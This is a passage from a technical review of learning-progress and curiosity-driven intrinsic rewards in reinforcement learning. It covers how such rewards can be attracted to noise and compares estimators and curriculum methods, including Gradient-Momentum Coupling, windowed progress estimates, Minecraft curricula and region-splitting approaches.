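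A simpler method is to measure how far the parameters move and skip the beliefs altogether. Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, tested this among 14 rewards in a deliberately simple world. Each action produces a number from its own source, and a separate learner predicts the average of that source with a single weight w. After each number, the learner applies

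w ← w + α · (number − w)

where α is the step size. The change in the weight is α times the prediction error. If α is constant, a reward for the size of the change is just the prediction error multiplied by a constant, and noise attracts the agent as strongly as before.

Linke and colleagues found that rewarding the amount of learning can still produce good behaviour if each learner is "introspective", meaning that it learns faster when progress is possible and more slowly when it is not. When an introspective learner faces pure noise, it reduces its learning rate α towards zero, and the reward fades. But this moves the problem from the reward to the learner, which now has to distinguish noise from its own ignorance.

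### Gradient-Momentum Coupling

Blad and colleagues separate learning from noise by checking whether successive changes to a parameter point the same way. As a network learns something real, many examples push a given parameter in the same direction. Once it has learned the odds of a random source, the outcomes push the parameter up and down about equally often.

Their method, Gradient-Momentum Coupling, keeps a running average of past gradients, called the momentum, for every parameter:

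m ← β · m + (1 − β) · g

where g is the average gradient over the latest batch of examples. In the main experiments β is 0.999, so each new batch counts for a thousandth of the average. The reward for an example x is

r(x) = (1/√d) · Σ |g_i(x) · m_i / s_i|

where d is the number of parameters, g_i(x) is the gradient that x produces for parameter i, m_i is that parameter's momentum and s_i is a scale.

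To compute the reward, the agent finds the gradient that x alone produces. It multiplies each component by the momentum of the same parameter, so an example scores highly if it affects the parameters that training is currently moving. Then it divides by s_i, because gradients of different parameters can differ by orders of magnitude. s_i is the running average of the squared gradient, with a minimum that depends on the parameter's size. Finally, the agent sums the absolute values. It updates the running averages only after scoring a batch, so it never compares an example with an average that already includes that example.

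With the absolute value, an example that pushes against the current direction scores as much as one that pushes with it. Blad and colleagues argue that both are relevant to what the network is learning, and that without the absolute value the agent would prefer examples that confirm the current direction.

If a parameter's gradient is always +1, its momentum approaches 1. If the gradient is +1 or −1 at random, the momentum typically stays within about 0.02 of zero, so the reward is roughly one-fiftieth as large. The reward from noise never quite reaches zero, because the agent takes the absolute value of each product of gradient and momentum, which prevents small positive and negative products from cancelling.

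#### Choosing among noisy groups of images

Blad and colleagues tested the method with a network that labels images of handwritten digits or everyday objects. They divided the ten labels into groups of one, two, three and four. At each step the agent chose a group, received an image from it and predicted the image's label. The environment drew that label at random from the group's labels each time, so the groups contained 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% label noise. Each experiment used 20 random seeds.

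An agent rewarded for prediction error strongly preferred the noisiest of the four groups. With Gradient-Momentum Coupling, the agent chose all four almost equally often.

An even spread means that noise did not attract the agent, but not that the agent avoided it. An agent with no reward also chooses evenly, because the training rule includes a bonus for varied choices. Once learning had levelled off, the agent with the new reward chose the noise-free group slightly less often than the others. In that group, both the gradient and the momentum are close to zero. In a noisy group, the momentum is small but the gradients remain large, so their product is slightly bigger. With β at 0.9999, the choices among the three noisy groups became nearly equal, and the gap to the noise-free group narrowed but did not close.

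In a second experiment, Blad and colleagues gave each image a fixed, arbitrary label from its group. The labels still had no meaning, but the network could memorise them. The table compares the network's average test loss over the course of training with that of an agent that chooses at random. Values below 1 are better than random choice.

| Reward | Digits, changing labels | Objects, changing labels | Digits, fixed labels | Objects, fixed labels |
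|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1.13 | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Squared size of the gradient | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Change in the group's loss | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| Gradient-Momentum Coupling | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.01 |

With changing labels, the new reward avoided the harm that prediction error caused, but did barely better than random choice. Prediction error did best when the labels were fixed, because every large error was then an opportunity to learn.

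The agent also studied the groups in a different order under each reward. With fixed labels, it chose the groups with the highest loss under the error reward and those whose loss was falling fastest under Gradient-Momentum Coupling. In one variant, a group was easy at first but hard to master. Under Gradient-Momentum Coupling, the agent visited this group briefly, left, and returned for good around the 35th pass through the data, when little remained to be learned from the other groups.

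Rewarding change in a group's loss, a simple form of absolute progress, produced the same order of study on the object images, although its estimates fluctuated much more. This weakens the case for looking at the learner itself, which rests on situations where loss does not track learning. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that their image experiments include no such situation and leave it for future work. The experiments do support a practical advantage, since measuring what the learner has learned gives a steadier signal and does not require a separate record of the error on each group.

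#### Turning around in a maze

They also tested the reward on MultiRoom, a set of mazes in which an agent passes through a chain of rooms with closed doors and receives a reward only at the end. The agent sees only a small area in front of it. When it turns, new things come into view, so a network that predicts the next view from the current one keeps making errors on turns. The filter of Pathak and colleagues, described earlier, cannot remove this noise because the agent itself triggers it.

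Blad and colleagues kept that filter and replaced only the reward, then ran each method with 50 random seeds in mazes of two, three, four and six rooms. In the two-room maze, the error reward did slightly worse than no internal reward. It helped in the three- and four-room mazes, but in the six-room maze it had almost no advantage, and the agent spent the great majority of its steps turning. With Gradient-Momentum Coupling, the agent still solved the six-room maze and turned less there than in any smaller maze.

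Both agents in this comparison multiplied their internal reward by the same weight, 0.0005, even though the two rewards have different natural scales. Blad and colleagues describe adjusting the scales only for the image experiments. Part of the gap between the agents may therefore reflect how strong each reward was, and a different weight might have helped the error reward. Blad and colleagues did not test Learning Progress Monitoring on these mazes, though they expect it would help as well.

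### What the learner can represent

Parameter change can also reflect learning that doesn't help the agent. In the fixed-label experiment, the network memorized meaningless labels, and Gradient-Momentum Coupling rewarded this as learning. Blad and colleagues accept that their method cannot tell memorization from learning that helps with a task, and regard this as a property of the goal itself. Schmidhuber's measure, which counts the length of the model, addresses this problem.

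The method also assumes that noise has no persistent direction over the period of the running average. Blad and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail when the agent's behaviour changes, because the agent then sees a different mix of situations.

Both kinds of measure require access to the learner's internal state. An observer can compute prediction error from predictions and outcomes alone, but computing information gain requires specifying the hypotheses and their probabilities, and computing the coupling reward requires the gradients for every parameter. Such access is possible with a program, but a psychologist studying a child has to assume a model of the child's beliefs.

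Even when a learner has access to the information it needs, what counts as noise still depends on what it can represent. In MultiRoom, an agent that remembered the rooms could predict much of what it would see on turning back. The network predicts only from the current view, so the reward treats these views as noise. Similarly, a learner whose hypotheses do not include the rule behind a pseudo-random sequence may become certain that the sequence is random, and its information gain will then be zero.

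Information gain can also persist on pure noise when none of the learner's hypotheses is true. Suppose the coin is fair, but the learner considers only two possibilities, that heads comes up 40% of the time or 60%. Heads and tails are equally strong evidence for opposite hypotheses, so the learner's confidence swings back and forth without ever settling. Its expected information gain on the nth toss falls only as about 0.08/√n nats, which adds up to about 160 nats over a million tosses. If one of the hypotheses were true, the total could not exceed 0.69 nats on average. A signed progress reward based on the exact expected loss would give the agent no net reward for the same tosses, because the learner started with the correct even odds and had no reducible error to remove.

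## Time windows and noisy progress estimates

An agent that cannot access its learner's parameters or beliefs must estimate progress from a record of results. It usually averages the results over a recent window of trials and subtracts the average over the previous window. Each average differs from the true success rate by chance, so the estimate is rarely exactly zero, even when the agent is learning nothing.

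### How far two windows differ by chance

Suppose each window contains n independent trials, and the result of one trial has variance σ². The average over a window then has variance σ²/n. The variance of a difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so on an activity where performance never changes, estimated progress has

mean = 0 and variance = σ²/n + σ²/n = 2σ²/n

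The mean is zero because irreducible noise adds equally to both averages, as the cancellation argument requires. The variance does not cancel, and it is larger for noisier activities.

A learner guessing a fair coin is right half the time, so σ is 0.5. The standard deviation of the estimated progress is then 0.22 with n = 10 trials per window and 0.07 with n = 100. In the sorting task, the success rate rises by 0.001 per trial, so the true difference between neighbouring windows is 0.01 when n is 10 and 0.1 when n is 100. The true difference grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

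| Trials per window | Standard deviation of the coin's estimate | True gain on sorting | Chance that the coin appears to improve more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 49% |
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 43% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 16% |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.1% |

With 10 trials per window, the agent chooses between the two activities barely better than at random. With 200, it almost never confuses them, but it needs 400 attempts for its first estimate, and by then its error rate on the sorting task has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. With long windows, the agent also takes longer to detect that learning has stopped. If it uses windows of 100 and masters the sorting task, its progress estimate is still 0.05 after 100 more attempts and reaches zero only after 200.

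The size of σ depends on how the agent measures error. With log loss, a learner that gives even odds on a fair coin loses exactly one bit on every toss, so its progress estimate does not fluctuate. Few random sources produce a constant loss like this. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the learner knows it, the loss is 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 bits for tails, which gives a standard deviation of 0.95 bits per toss.

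### Choosing the gap

Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, worked out how far apart the two measurements should be. Their estimator averages n results at one moment and n at a moment Δt earlier, then divides the difference by Δt to give a rate. If the gap is too short, it mostly measures the slope of the noise. If the gap is too long, it misses recent changes in the learning curve. The expected squared error is approximately

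2σ²/(nΔt²) + ¼ · μ″² · Δt²

where μ″ is the curvature of the learning curve. The first term is the chance fluctuation and the second comes from treating a bending curve as straight. The total is smallest at

Δt = (8σ²/(nμ″²))^(1/4)

Because of the fourth root, doubling the noise variance lengthens the best gap by only 19%, and halving it takes sixteen times as many results. On a straight learning curve, including the flat curve for a coin, the curvature is zero and a longer gap is always better. An agent can't easily calculate the best gap because it would need to know the curvature, which is harder to estimate from noisy results than the slope.

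An agent can also use its results more efficiently by fitting a straight line through them. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) does this in a program that chooses which task a learner should practise next. One of its algorithms stores the last K scores on each task and their times, and uses the slope of the fitted line as the progress estimate. For 2n evenly spaced results, the variance of this slope is about 1.5σ²/n³, compared with 2σ²/n³ for two windows of n results each.

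Their simplest algorithm takes the change in score since the learner last practised the task and keeps a running average Q of these changes, giving each new one a weight α. This smooths less than one might expect. Each score enters one change with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign, and after the cancellations

Q = α · (latest score − running average of earlier scores)

The latest score therefore contributes all of its noise, however long the running average is. *TransCurriculum* (2026), a method for training robots to move, makes the same comparison directly, subtracting a running average from the latest episode's reward. For a coin flip, this difference would fluctuate by at least 0.5. *TransCurriculum* also uses a neural network to generalize across neighbouring training conditions, which may provide the averaging that the subtraction lacks.

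### When fluctuations count as progress

These fluctuations average out of signed progress in the long run, because gains and losses on a coin roughly cancel. Many systems use absolute progress instead, so that the agent also returns to tasks on which it is getting worse. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes the standard approach as a measure that prioritizes the largest improvements or deteriorations over a window.

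When an estimate has a normal distribution with mean zero, its average absolute size is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected absolute progress on pure noise is therefore

√(2/π) · σ√(2/n) = 2σ/√(πn)

For a coin, this is 0.18 when n is 10, or eighteen times the true gain on the sorting task. When n is 100, it is 0.056, while the sorting task gives about 0.10. The reward is proportional to σ, so among activities where the agent has nothing left to learn, the noisiest earns the most. The mastered switch earns zero because its results never vary.

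Total absolute progress also has no upper limit. Signed progress on the sorting task adds up to 0.5 as the success rate rises from 0.5 to 1, whereas an agent that watches a million coin tosses in windows of 10 accumulates about 18,000 in absolute progress.

Clipped progress gives noise half as much reward on average, σ/√(πn), or 0.09 for a coin when n is 10, because it keeps the positive fluctuations and discards the negative ones. Bhaskara and Wang clipped the rewards in their grid experiment because they considered negative values artefacts of noisy estimates. Many of the small positive values are artefacts too, and clipping keeps those. In the last 5,000 steps, their agent with the one-step progress reward spent 32.2% of its time in the learnable half of the grid, less than an agent moving at random. Clipping is unlikely to be the main reason, since that reward was also biased by scoring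 outcomes the learner had just trained on.

Signed progress can also mislead an agent that compares many activities and picks the one with the highest estimate. Among ten fair coins, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.34 when n is 10 and 0.11 when n is 100. Against ten coins, the sorting task has the highest estimate only about 10% of the time when n is 10 and 46% when n is 100.

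A high estimate for a coin usually means that its recent window was lucky, and the next estimate subtracts that window. The next estimate is therefore negative on average, about minus half the previous one, so the agent leaves the coin, often for another that has just had a lucky run. Bhaskara and Wang describe a similar correction in their own method, which subtracts an estimated noise floor from the error. If the estimate is too low for some noisy place, the reward there stays high, so the agent keeps returning, and the extra data raises the estimate. Underestimating progress on a learnable task is a more lasting mistake, because the agent stops practising the task and gets no new results to correct the estimate. This is one reason to choose some tasks at random, as Matiisen and colleagues do in several of their algorithms.

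Another of their algorithms draws one recent progress value for each task and practises the task with the highest draw. It needs no separate exploration rule, but it favours tasks whose progress values vary widely, and noise increases that variation. Their experiments include no unlearnable task, so they do not test this weakness. In the experiments on adding numbers of up to nine digits, their methods beat the best hand-designed curriculum, and almost every algorithm worked better with the absolute value of estimated progress than with the signed value.

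### Memorized noise

Longer windows make a progress estimate less noisy, but they don't remove the bias that comes from measuring error on outcomes the learner has already trained on. Suppose someone labels a thousand pictures by coin toss and never changes the labels. A large enough neural network can memorize all of them. Its error on these pictures falls from 50% to zero, which looks like progress, but its error on new pictures labelled the same way stays at 50%.

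Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, analysed the one-step version of the problem. Their prediction gain is the fall in the learner's loss on an example x after it trains on x. Self-prediction gain is the fall in loss on a second example from the same task, which the learner did not train on. For small training steps, they compare the expected values of the two:

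self-prediction gain ≈ true progress

prediction gain ≈ true progress + α · (variance of the gradient)

where α is the learning rate and the gradient is the direction in which an example pushes the parameters. Once the learner has settled on a random source, the pushes average zero and true progress is zero, but each outcome still pushes somewhere, so the variance is not zero. If two tasks offer equal true progress, prediction gain therefore favours the one with the more variable gradient.

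For the coin predictor described earlier, which has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, prediction gain, the biased signal, is about +0.01 nats whichever way the next toss lands. Self-prediction gain, the unbiased signal, is about +0.01 if a further toss lands the same way and −0.01 if it does not, so it fluctuates but averages almost zero.

Graves and colleagues tested both signals on a recurrent neural network whose tasks were chosen by a bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which of several options gives the highest reward. In one set of tasks, the network was trained on texts generated by eleven statistical models of the King James Bible, ranging from almost structureless to highly structured. Both signals gradually moved the network towards the structured text, although less decisively than several signals based on growth in the network's complexity. On a set of 169 copying tasks,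 the network learned somewhat faster with either signal than with tasks chosen uniformly at random. On 20 kinds of question answering, prediction gain was clearly better than uniform choice, and self-prediction gain had a smaller advantage.

In ordinary training, the biased signal was the most consistent, probably because the copying and question-answering tasks were all meant to be learnable. Its bias towards noise would then have had little effect, while self-prediction gain still had the extra variance of a second example. Graves and colleagues also tested gradient prediction gain, an approximation that takes less compute and equals the squared length of the gradient. It did much worse on the copying tasks than choosing tasks uniformly at random.

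The experiments also showed that uniform choice is hard to beat. Graves and colleagues suggest that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest dominate its training even when it practises all of them equally. Collier and Beel (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Syllabuses for Curriculum Learning*, compared prediction gain with several hand-made schedules on three sequence-learning tasks. Prediction gain was very competitive in speed of learning, but the best schedule differed from task to task, and the choice of schedule had little effect on how well the trained network generalized.

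#### Testing on outcomes the learner has not seen

The direct way to keep memorized noise from counting as progress is to measure error on held-out outcomes, which the learner never trains on. But this leaves the learner with less data to learn from. Leave-one-out error avoids this by training the learner on all outcomes except one, testing it on that one, and repeating the process for each outcome. This takes little compute for a learner that only counts, because it can subtract one from a count, but a lot for a large network, which has to train again each time. Leave-one-out error can also be misleading. If a learner always guesses the more common side of a coin and has seen ten heads and ten tails, leaving out any toss makes the other side more common, so the leave-one-out error is 100%.

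Held-out outcomes also let the agent remove most of the window noise. The agent can store the old learner and test both versions on the same new outcomes, instead of comparing the old learner's results on old trials with the new learner's results on new ones. If both versions make the same guess about a coin, the difference between their scores is zero on every toss, not just on average. Self-prediction gain works this way. The method requires storing and running a second copy of the learner, so it works for programs but not for people.

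Hou and colleagues considered storing the old version of the model for Learning Progress Monitoring, but chose to predict its error instead. As a result, the noise in the current outcome stays in their reward. If they tested the old and current versions on the same new outcome, the difference between the two errors would be almost exactly zero each time for a source the learner has learned all it can about.

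New outcomes must also be independent of the outcome whose value the agent is measuring. Elmoznino and colleagues studied a reward for how much seeing one observation, rather than having it hidden, improves predictions of all later ones. They prove that when each state depends on the last, the expected reward contains an extra term, the information that the observation carries about the next state even for a learner that knows all the rules. This term does not go away as the learner improves.

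If a marker moves one step left or right at random, a learner that knows its position two steps ago but not one step ago has 1.5 bits of uncertainty about its current position. Seeing the position one step ago reduces this to 1 bit. Each observation therefore gives a reward of half a bit, even though the learner already knows the odds and learns nothing about how the marker moves. A screen of white noise gives no reward because its successive pictures are unrelated, but randomness that drifts can hold the agent's attention permanently. When outcomes depend only on the agent's latest action and the fixed rules of the world, this extra reward is zero, and over long runs the total reward approaches information gain.

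### Fast and slow averages in Minecraft

Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI ran a large practical test of progress estimates in the video game *Minecraft*. Their agent had five minutes to obtain a named item, one of 107 possible items. Many items require others first, so an agent that practises all of them equally spends most of its time on tasks it cannot yet do.

They explain why they didn't choose tasks with a middling success rate, as earlier systems had. Jungle planks are only available in a jungle. If the agent starts in a jungle 20% of the time, its success rate can never exceed 20%, however well it plays, and a rule that favours middling success rates might keep selecting the task after the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

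For each task, the agent keeps a running average of success, p_fast, and a running average of p_fast itself, p_slow. Progress is the gap between them. When the success rate rises steadily, both averages lag behind it, and p_slow lags further, so the gap settles at a constant value. When improvement stops, the gap closes. If each new trial has a weight of 0.01 in the running averages, the gap on the sorting task would settle at 0.1, while the gap on a coin would have a standard deviation of 0.025. The signal-to-noise ratio is the same as with two windows of 200 trials, but the agent stores only two numbers per task.

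Kanitscheider and colleagues also wanted the agent to learn many items rather than perfect a few. Before subtracting, they pass each average through the function

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

which stretches differences between small success rates and compresses differences between large ones. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 becomes a gain of 0.19, and a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 a gain of 0.02. The stretching also makes up for the delay in the running averages, because a task's success rate is lowest just when the agent begins to learn it.

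The function f changes which kinds of noise attract the agent. Near a success rate of 0.5, it shrinks small fluctuations to about a third of their size, so a fair coin becomes less attractive. Near 0.05, it multiplies them by about 4.6. After this scaling, a lottery that pays out one time in twenty would produce fluctuations more than five times as large as a coin's. Kanitscheider and colleagues point out that a task with no true progress has the same expected success rate in both averages. With a limited number of trials, however, the two averages still differ.

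The final step gives about 90% of the practice to the 20% of tasks with the largest scores. Some tasks will always be in the top 20%, even when all the differences in score are due to chance.

| Training method | Items learned, out of 107 |
|---|---|
| Items chosen uniformly | 17 |
| Uniform choice, with a bonus for collecting any item | 43 |
| Uniform choice, with a bonus only for items not yet learned | about 70 |
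| The same bonus, with clipped progress choosing the items | 79 |
| The same bonus, with absolute progress choosing the items | 82 |

An item counts as learned here if the agent obtains it more than 5% of the time. Most of the improvement came from the bonuses, and choosing by progress added about a dozen items. Each row comes from a single run, which took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, so the three-item difference between clipped and absolute progress is weak evidence by itself.

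The task list also accidentally included six items that the agent could not obtain. These tasks were unlearnable but not noisy. Because the agent always failed at them, their outcomes had zero variance, so there were no fluctuations that could register as learning progress. The experiment therefore shows that the estimates work well enough on a long list of mostly learnable tasks, but it is weaker evidence of how they would perform on a set of tasks whose outcomes are random.

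### Current practice

Recent systems use much the same estimators. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) train an agent on 256 goals in a simplified game modelled partly on Minecraft. They combine running estimates of progress on each goal with a language model's judgments about which goals will help with others and which the agent is ready to practise. They note that progress estimates are noisy because they rest on limited and possibly outdated results, and they list the usual remedies as moving averages, fitted slopes, fresh tests of every task in each round, and some uniform practice.

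Others avoid comparing two points in time. *Actor-Curator* (2026), a method for choosing the problems on which to train a language model, uses a signal that a single group of attempts can supply. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the signal is

2√(p(1 − p))

which is highest at a success rate of 50%. For a result that is either right or wrong, √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation σ of one attempt, so the signal is exactly twice the noise level. A fair coin would get the highest possible score, and the jungle planks would get 80% of it. This matters less for problems with checkable answers, where a success rate of 50% usually means that the model has partly learned how to solve them. The signal depends on the designer having kept coins out of the problem set.

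Some of the other recent methods described earlier train a second model to supply the missing average. The rest, such as *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, estimate progress from the learner's parameters because comparisons of successive losses are unstable.

None of these methods removes a limit that Pappalardo and colleagues point out. The benefit of more practice depends on the learner's current state, but even an exact measurement of past progress describes only the learner during the window. If the agent has never succeeded at a task, every window contains only failures, so the estimate stays at zero whether the task is impossible or the agent is one attempt away from its first success.

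## How dividing the world into tasks changes the signal

The calculations so far assumed that all the results in a window come from one activity. But a robot moving around a room produces a single stream of errors from many situations. If it averages that stream without separating the situations, it can register progress just by moving from a place it predicts badly to one it predicts well.

In *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, Oudeyer and Kaplan raised this objection to an earlier progress-seeking design of their own. In their example, a mobile robot bumps into walls at random and then stops to look at one. It cannot predict how it will bounce, but it can easily predict a motionless wall, so its prediction error falls and the design counts the fall as learning. In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004) describe a robot in front of a noisy television that gets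 the same effect by closing its eyes.

### The round trip between a television and a wall

Suppose the robot's error is always 1 in front of the television and 0 in front of a blank wall, and its reward is the previous error minus the current one. Walking to the wall gives a reward of 1 and walking back gives −1, so without discounting, the signed rewards for a round trip add up to zero. With clipped rewards, each round trip gives 1, no matter how many the robot has already made, and with absolute rewards it gives 2. Mastering the sorting task described earlier gives 0.5 in total, so a robot with clipped rewards gets more from one round trip than from learning the whole rule.

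Signed rewards fail differently once the agent discounts the future. As explained earlier, the discounted total reward equals the first error minus a weighted average of the later ones. The agent cannot change the first error, so it gets the most reward by keeping later errors as small as possible, which it does by walking to the wall and staying there.

Oudeyer and Kaplan expected the robot to alternate between the two places, but their action rule, applied to a single pooled record, also leads to the wall. Their robot picks the action with the highest predicted progress one step ahead. The other errors in both windows are already fixed, so the choice affects only the next error, and the robot always picks the most predictable action. The robot would alternate only if the reward counted falls in error more heavily than rises. Under either kind of reward, the signal depends on where the agent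 goes rather than on what it learns.

### Giving each region its own record

Oudeyer and Kaplan address this by comparing each error only with earlier errors in similar situations. A robot that has just closed its eyes then compares its error with its error the last time its eyes were closed, and finds no progress. Schmidhuber's 1991 system already compared errors within the same situation, which is simple in a world of 100 separate states. A robot with continuous sensors never meets the same situation twice, so it needs a rule for deciding which situations count as similar.

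*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes the full method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. The robot stores each experience as a list of numbers giving its sensor readings, the settings of its action and the sensor readings that followed. At first all experiences belong to one region. Whenever a region holds more than a set number of experiences, the robot splits it in two. The threshold was 250 in Oudeyer and Kaplan's first simulation and 50 in the first experiment with a physical robot.

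To make a split, the robot chooses one sensor or action setting and a cut value, and puts the examples below the value in region A and the rest in region B. It chooses the cut that minimises

n_A · V_A + n_B · V_B

where n is the number of examples in a region and V is the variance of their outcomes. The rule therefore groups situations that have similar consequences.

Each region has its own predictor and its own list of errors. Progress in a region is the average of the 25 errors ending 15 visits ago minus the average of the latest 25, counting only visits to that region. To choose an action, the robot considers several candidates and usually takes the one whose region has the most progress. Sometimes it acts at random instead.

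The two averages share ten errors, which cancel, so the estimate compares the newest 15 of the 40 errors with the oldest 15. For a coin, the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.11, while the true gain on the sorting task over 15 attempts is 0.015. With windows this short, the method works best when learning is fast or outcomes are not very noisy.

#### The toy that responds to sounds

The main test of whether the method avoids noise used a simulated two-wheeled robot that could emit sounds. A toy in the room moved at random if the sound was in the lowest third of the frequency range, stood still if it was in the middle third, and jumped to the robot if it was in the highest. The robot tried to predict its distance from the toy. This was easy with high sounds, learnable from the wheel speeds with middle sounds, and impossible with low sounds.

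In Oudeyer and Kaplan's simulation, the robot began with no information about which of its three action settings mattered. The first split separated high sounds from the rest, and a later one separated low sounds from middle ones. The robot concentrated on high sounds until it could predict their effect, then moved on to middle sounds. It spent little time on low ones.

Oudeyer and colleagues then measured how well the robot predicted the effects of middle sounds. For about the first 3,000 actions, a robot acting at random did best, because a third of its actions produced middle sounds while the curious robot was still exploring high ones. After that, the curious robot spent about 85% of its time on middle sounds and soon overtook the others. Over 100 repetitions, it finished learning about 2.6 times faster than the random robot.

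A second experiment put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. It could turn its head, bite and strike with a leg, and it tried to predict the readings of three simple sensors. In one run, it looked around, then bit and struck in all directions, and later bit the toy it could bite and struck the one it could hit. Oudeyer and colleagues also ran 200 simulations with a model built from the robot's recorded experience. All included a period of frequent successful biting, and 78% included one of successful hitting. The method can therefore produce an orderly sequence of activities, but the mat had no deliberate source of noise, so the evidence about noise comes from the toy that responds to sounds.

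#### What the splitting rule misses

The splitting rule uses the variance of outcomes, which does not show whether the robot could learn to predict them. If the two classes in the sorting task are equally common, the outcomes vary as much as those of a fair coin. Separating the coin from the sorting task then leaves the total variance unchanged, so the rule does not favor that cut. It can still find the classes by cutting on a feature of the shapes, but only if one feature can tell many of the shapes apart.

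Splitting also brings back a temporary form of the original problem. Each new region gets a fresh predictor trained on its share of the examples, but inherits the parent's full list of errors. Suppose a region covered the television and the wall equally, and its average error was 0.5. After a split, the wall's region adds zeros to a list that averages 0.5. Between its 15th and 25th new visits, it shows progress of about 0.3, although the robot has learned nothing. The television's region shows negative progress of the same size. Both effects vanish after 40 new visits.

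After the first split in the sound experiment, the error fell sharply in the region of easy sounds and rose in the other region. Oudeyer and colleagues argue that this difference explains why the robot preferred easy sounds. The robot was certainly learning about those sounds, but part of the difference probably came from the inherited errors.

### Regions that are too large or too small

A large region can mix learnable tasks with noise, which weakens the learning-progress signal. Suppose nine-tenths of the visits to a region are coin tosses and one-tenth are attempts at the sorting task. When the error on sorting falls by 0.1, the region's average error falls by only 0.01. If the agent chooses at random within the region, it also practises sorting a tenth as often, so progress per visit is a hundred times smaller than in a region that contains only sorting.

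The coin's fluctuations are as large as before. For the true gain to equal one standard deviation of the estimate, windows must hold about 80 attempts for the sorting task alone and about 1,700 for the mixed region. By the time the agent has filled two of the 1,700-attempt windows, it has made about 340 of the 500 sorting attempts it needs to master the rule.

The region's average error can also change because the mix of visits changes. If the share of visits to the television falls from 90% to 80% and the rest go to the wall, the average error drops by 0.1. This is the same effect as walking from the television to the wall, but within a single region.

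Very small regions avoid this mixing, but each has too few results for a steady estimate. The robot dog had five action settings. Dividing each into ten intervals would make 100,000 regions, and collecting 40 errors in each would take four million actions. According to Oudeyer and colleagues, the robot would need about 34 days for three million actions, so four million would take about 45 days, even if the robot visited all regions equally often.

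#### A supply of new noise

Small regions have another problem if each one starts with an untrained predictor. As explained earlier, a new random source yields some real progress while the learner finds out its odds. The total from one source is limited, but it can grow without limit as the learner meets new sources. In a hall of slot machines, each with its own fixed odds and all odds equally likely, a predictor that starts each machine at even odds gains about 0.28 bits per machine on average. An agent that switches to a new machine whenever the old one stops yielding progress will collect this reward for as long as there are new machines.

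Sharing one predictor among the machines helps if they are alike. If every machine is fair, the predictor will start the thousandth one at even odds and have nothing left to learn. If the odds differ, even an ideal learner has something new to learn from each machine. The reward then measures learning correctly, but it is a poor guide to behaviour because knowing one machine's odds is useless anywhere else.

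Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity reduces the problem by creating new regions only by splitting existing ones, so each new predictor starts with inherited examples. The robots also used a very simple predictor, which finds the most similar past situation and predicts the same outcome. If the outcomes are pure noise with variance σ², its expected squared error is 2σ², whether it has one example or a thousand. It therefore shows no start-up progress on noise after its first example, so the experiments did not test what happens when new noise keeps arriving.

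### Grouping goals by progress

*Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) divides up the robot's possible goals instead of its situations and actions. A robot may have many ways to achieve one result. In the paper's example, it could learn ten ways to push a ball forward instead of learning to push it in ten directions. The robot picks a goal, such as a position for its hand, and tries to reach it. Its competence is the negative squared distance between the goal and the point it reached, or zero if it came close enough.

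A region's interest is the absolute change in average competence between the older and newer halves of its recent attempts. When a region has received enough attempts, the robot tries a number of random cuts and keeps the one that maximises

n_A · n_B · |interest_A − interest_B|

This rule compares progress directly, so it can separate a coin from a learnable task even when their outcomes vary equally. But because it picks the largest difference between noisy estimates, it will also find differences where none exist.

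Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) note in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* that the region method is known to split too much. In their version, they rejected any cut that left a region with fewer than 20 examples or less than a sixth of the original range in any dimension. They compared it with their own method, which has no regions. A teacher program chose the height and spacing of obstacles on a track where a simulated two-legged walker practised. After each attempt, the teacher found the most similar earlier track and measured progress as the absolute difference between the two scores.

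The teacher then fitted a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, to the settings and progress values of the last 250 tracks. It tried two to ten clouds and kept the number with the best fit after a penalty for complexity. For 80% of tracks, it chose a cloud with probability proportional to its average progress and drew the next track from it. The other 20% were random.

Portelas and colleagues tested the methods on impossible tasks by raising the maximum obstacle height from 3 to 5, but still measured performance on the original range. The table gives the percentage of test tracks that the walker mastered, averaged over 32 runs.

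| Teacher | Heights up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, absolute progress | 39.6 | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| Mixture, positive progress only | 33.3 | 27.6 | 24.1 |
| Region splitting | 32.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 |
| Random tracks | 18.2 | 17.4 | 12.6 |

With the tallest obstacles, the mixture with absolute progress lost 13% of its original performance. Region splitting lost 36%, slightly more than random choice did, but still finished well ahead of random choice. Region splitting also performed less well with many dimensions. In simplified simulations with three or four settings, it eventually fell behind random choice.

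These results concern impossible tracks, on which the walker presumably fails in much the same way each time. The progress measure handles tasks with random results poorly because it takes the absolute difference between two single attempts, and averaging over a cloud afterwards does not remove the noise. For a coin scored 0 or 1, the average difference is 0.5. For the sorting task, where the success rate starts at 0.5 and rises, it can never exceed 0.5. A teacher using this measure would therefore never prefer the sorting task, which the learner can learn, to the coin.

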